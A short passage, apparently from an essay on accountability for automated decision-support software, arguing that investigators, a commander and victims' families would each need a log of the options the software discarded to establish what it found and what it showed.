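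An investigator would need a log that includes the discarded options to tell these cases apart. The commander would need the same log to prove that the line never appeared on the screen, and the victims' families would need it to prove that the software had found the line.
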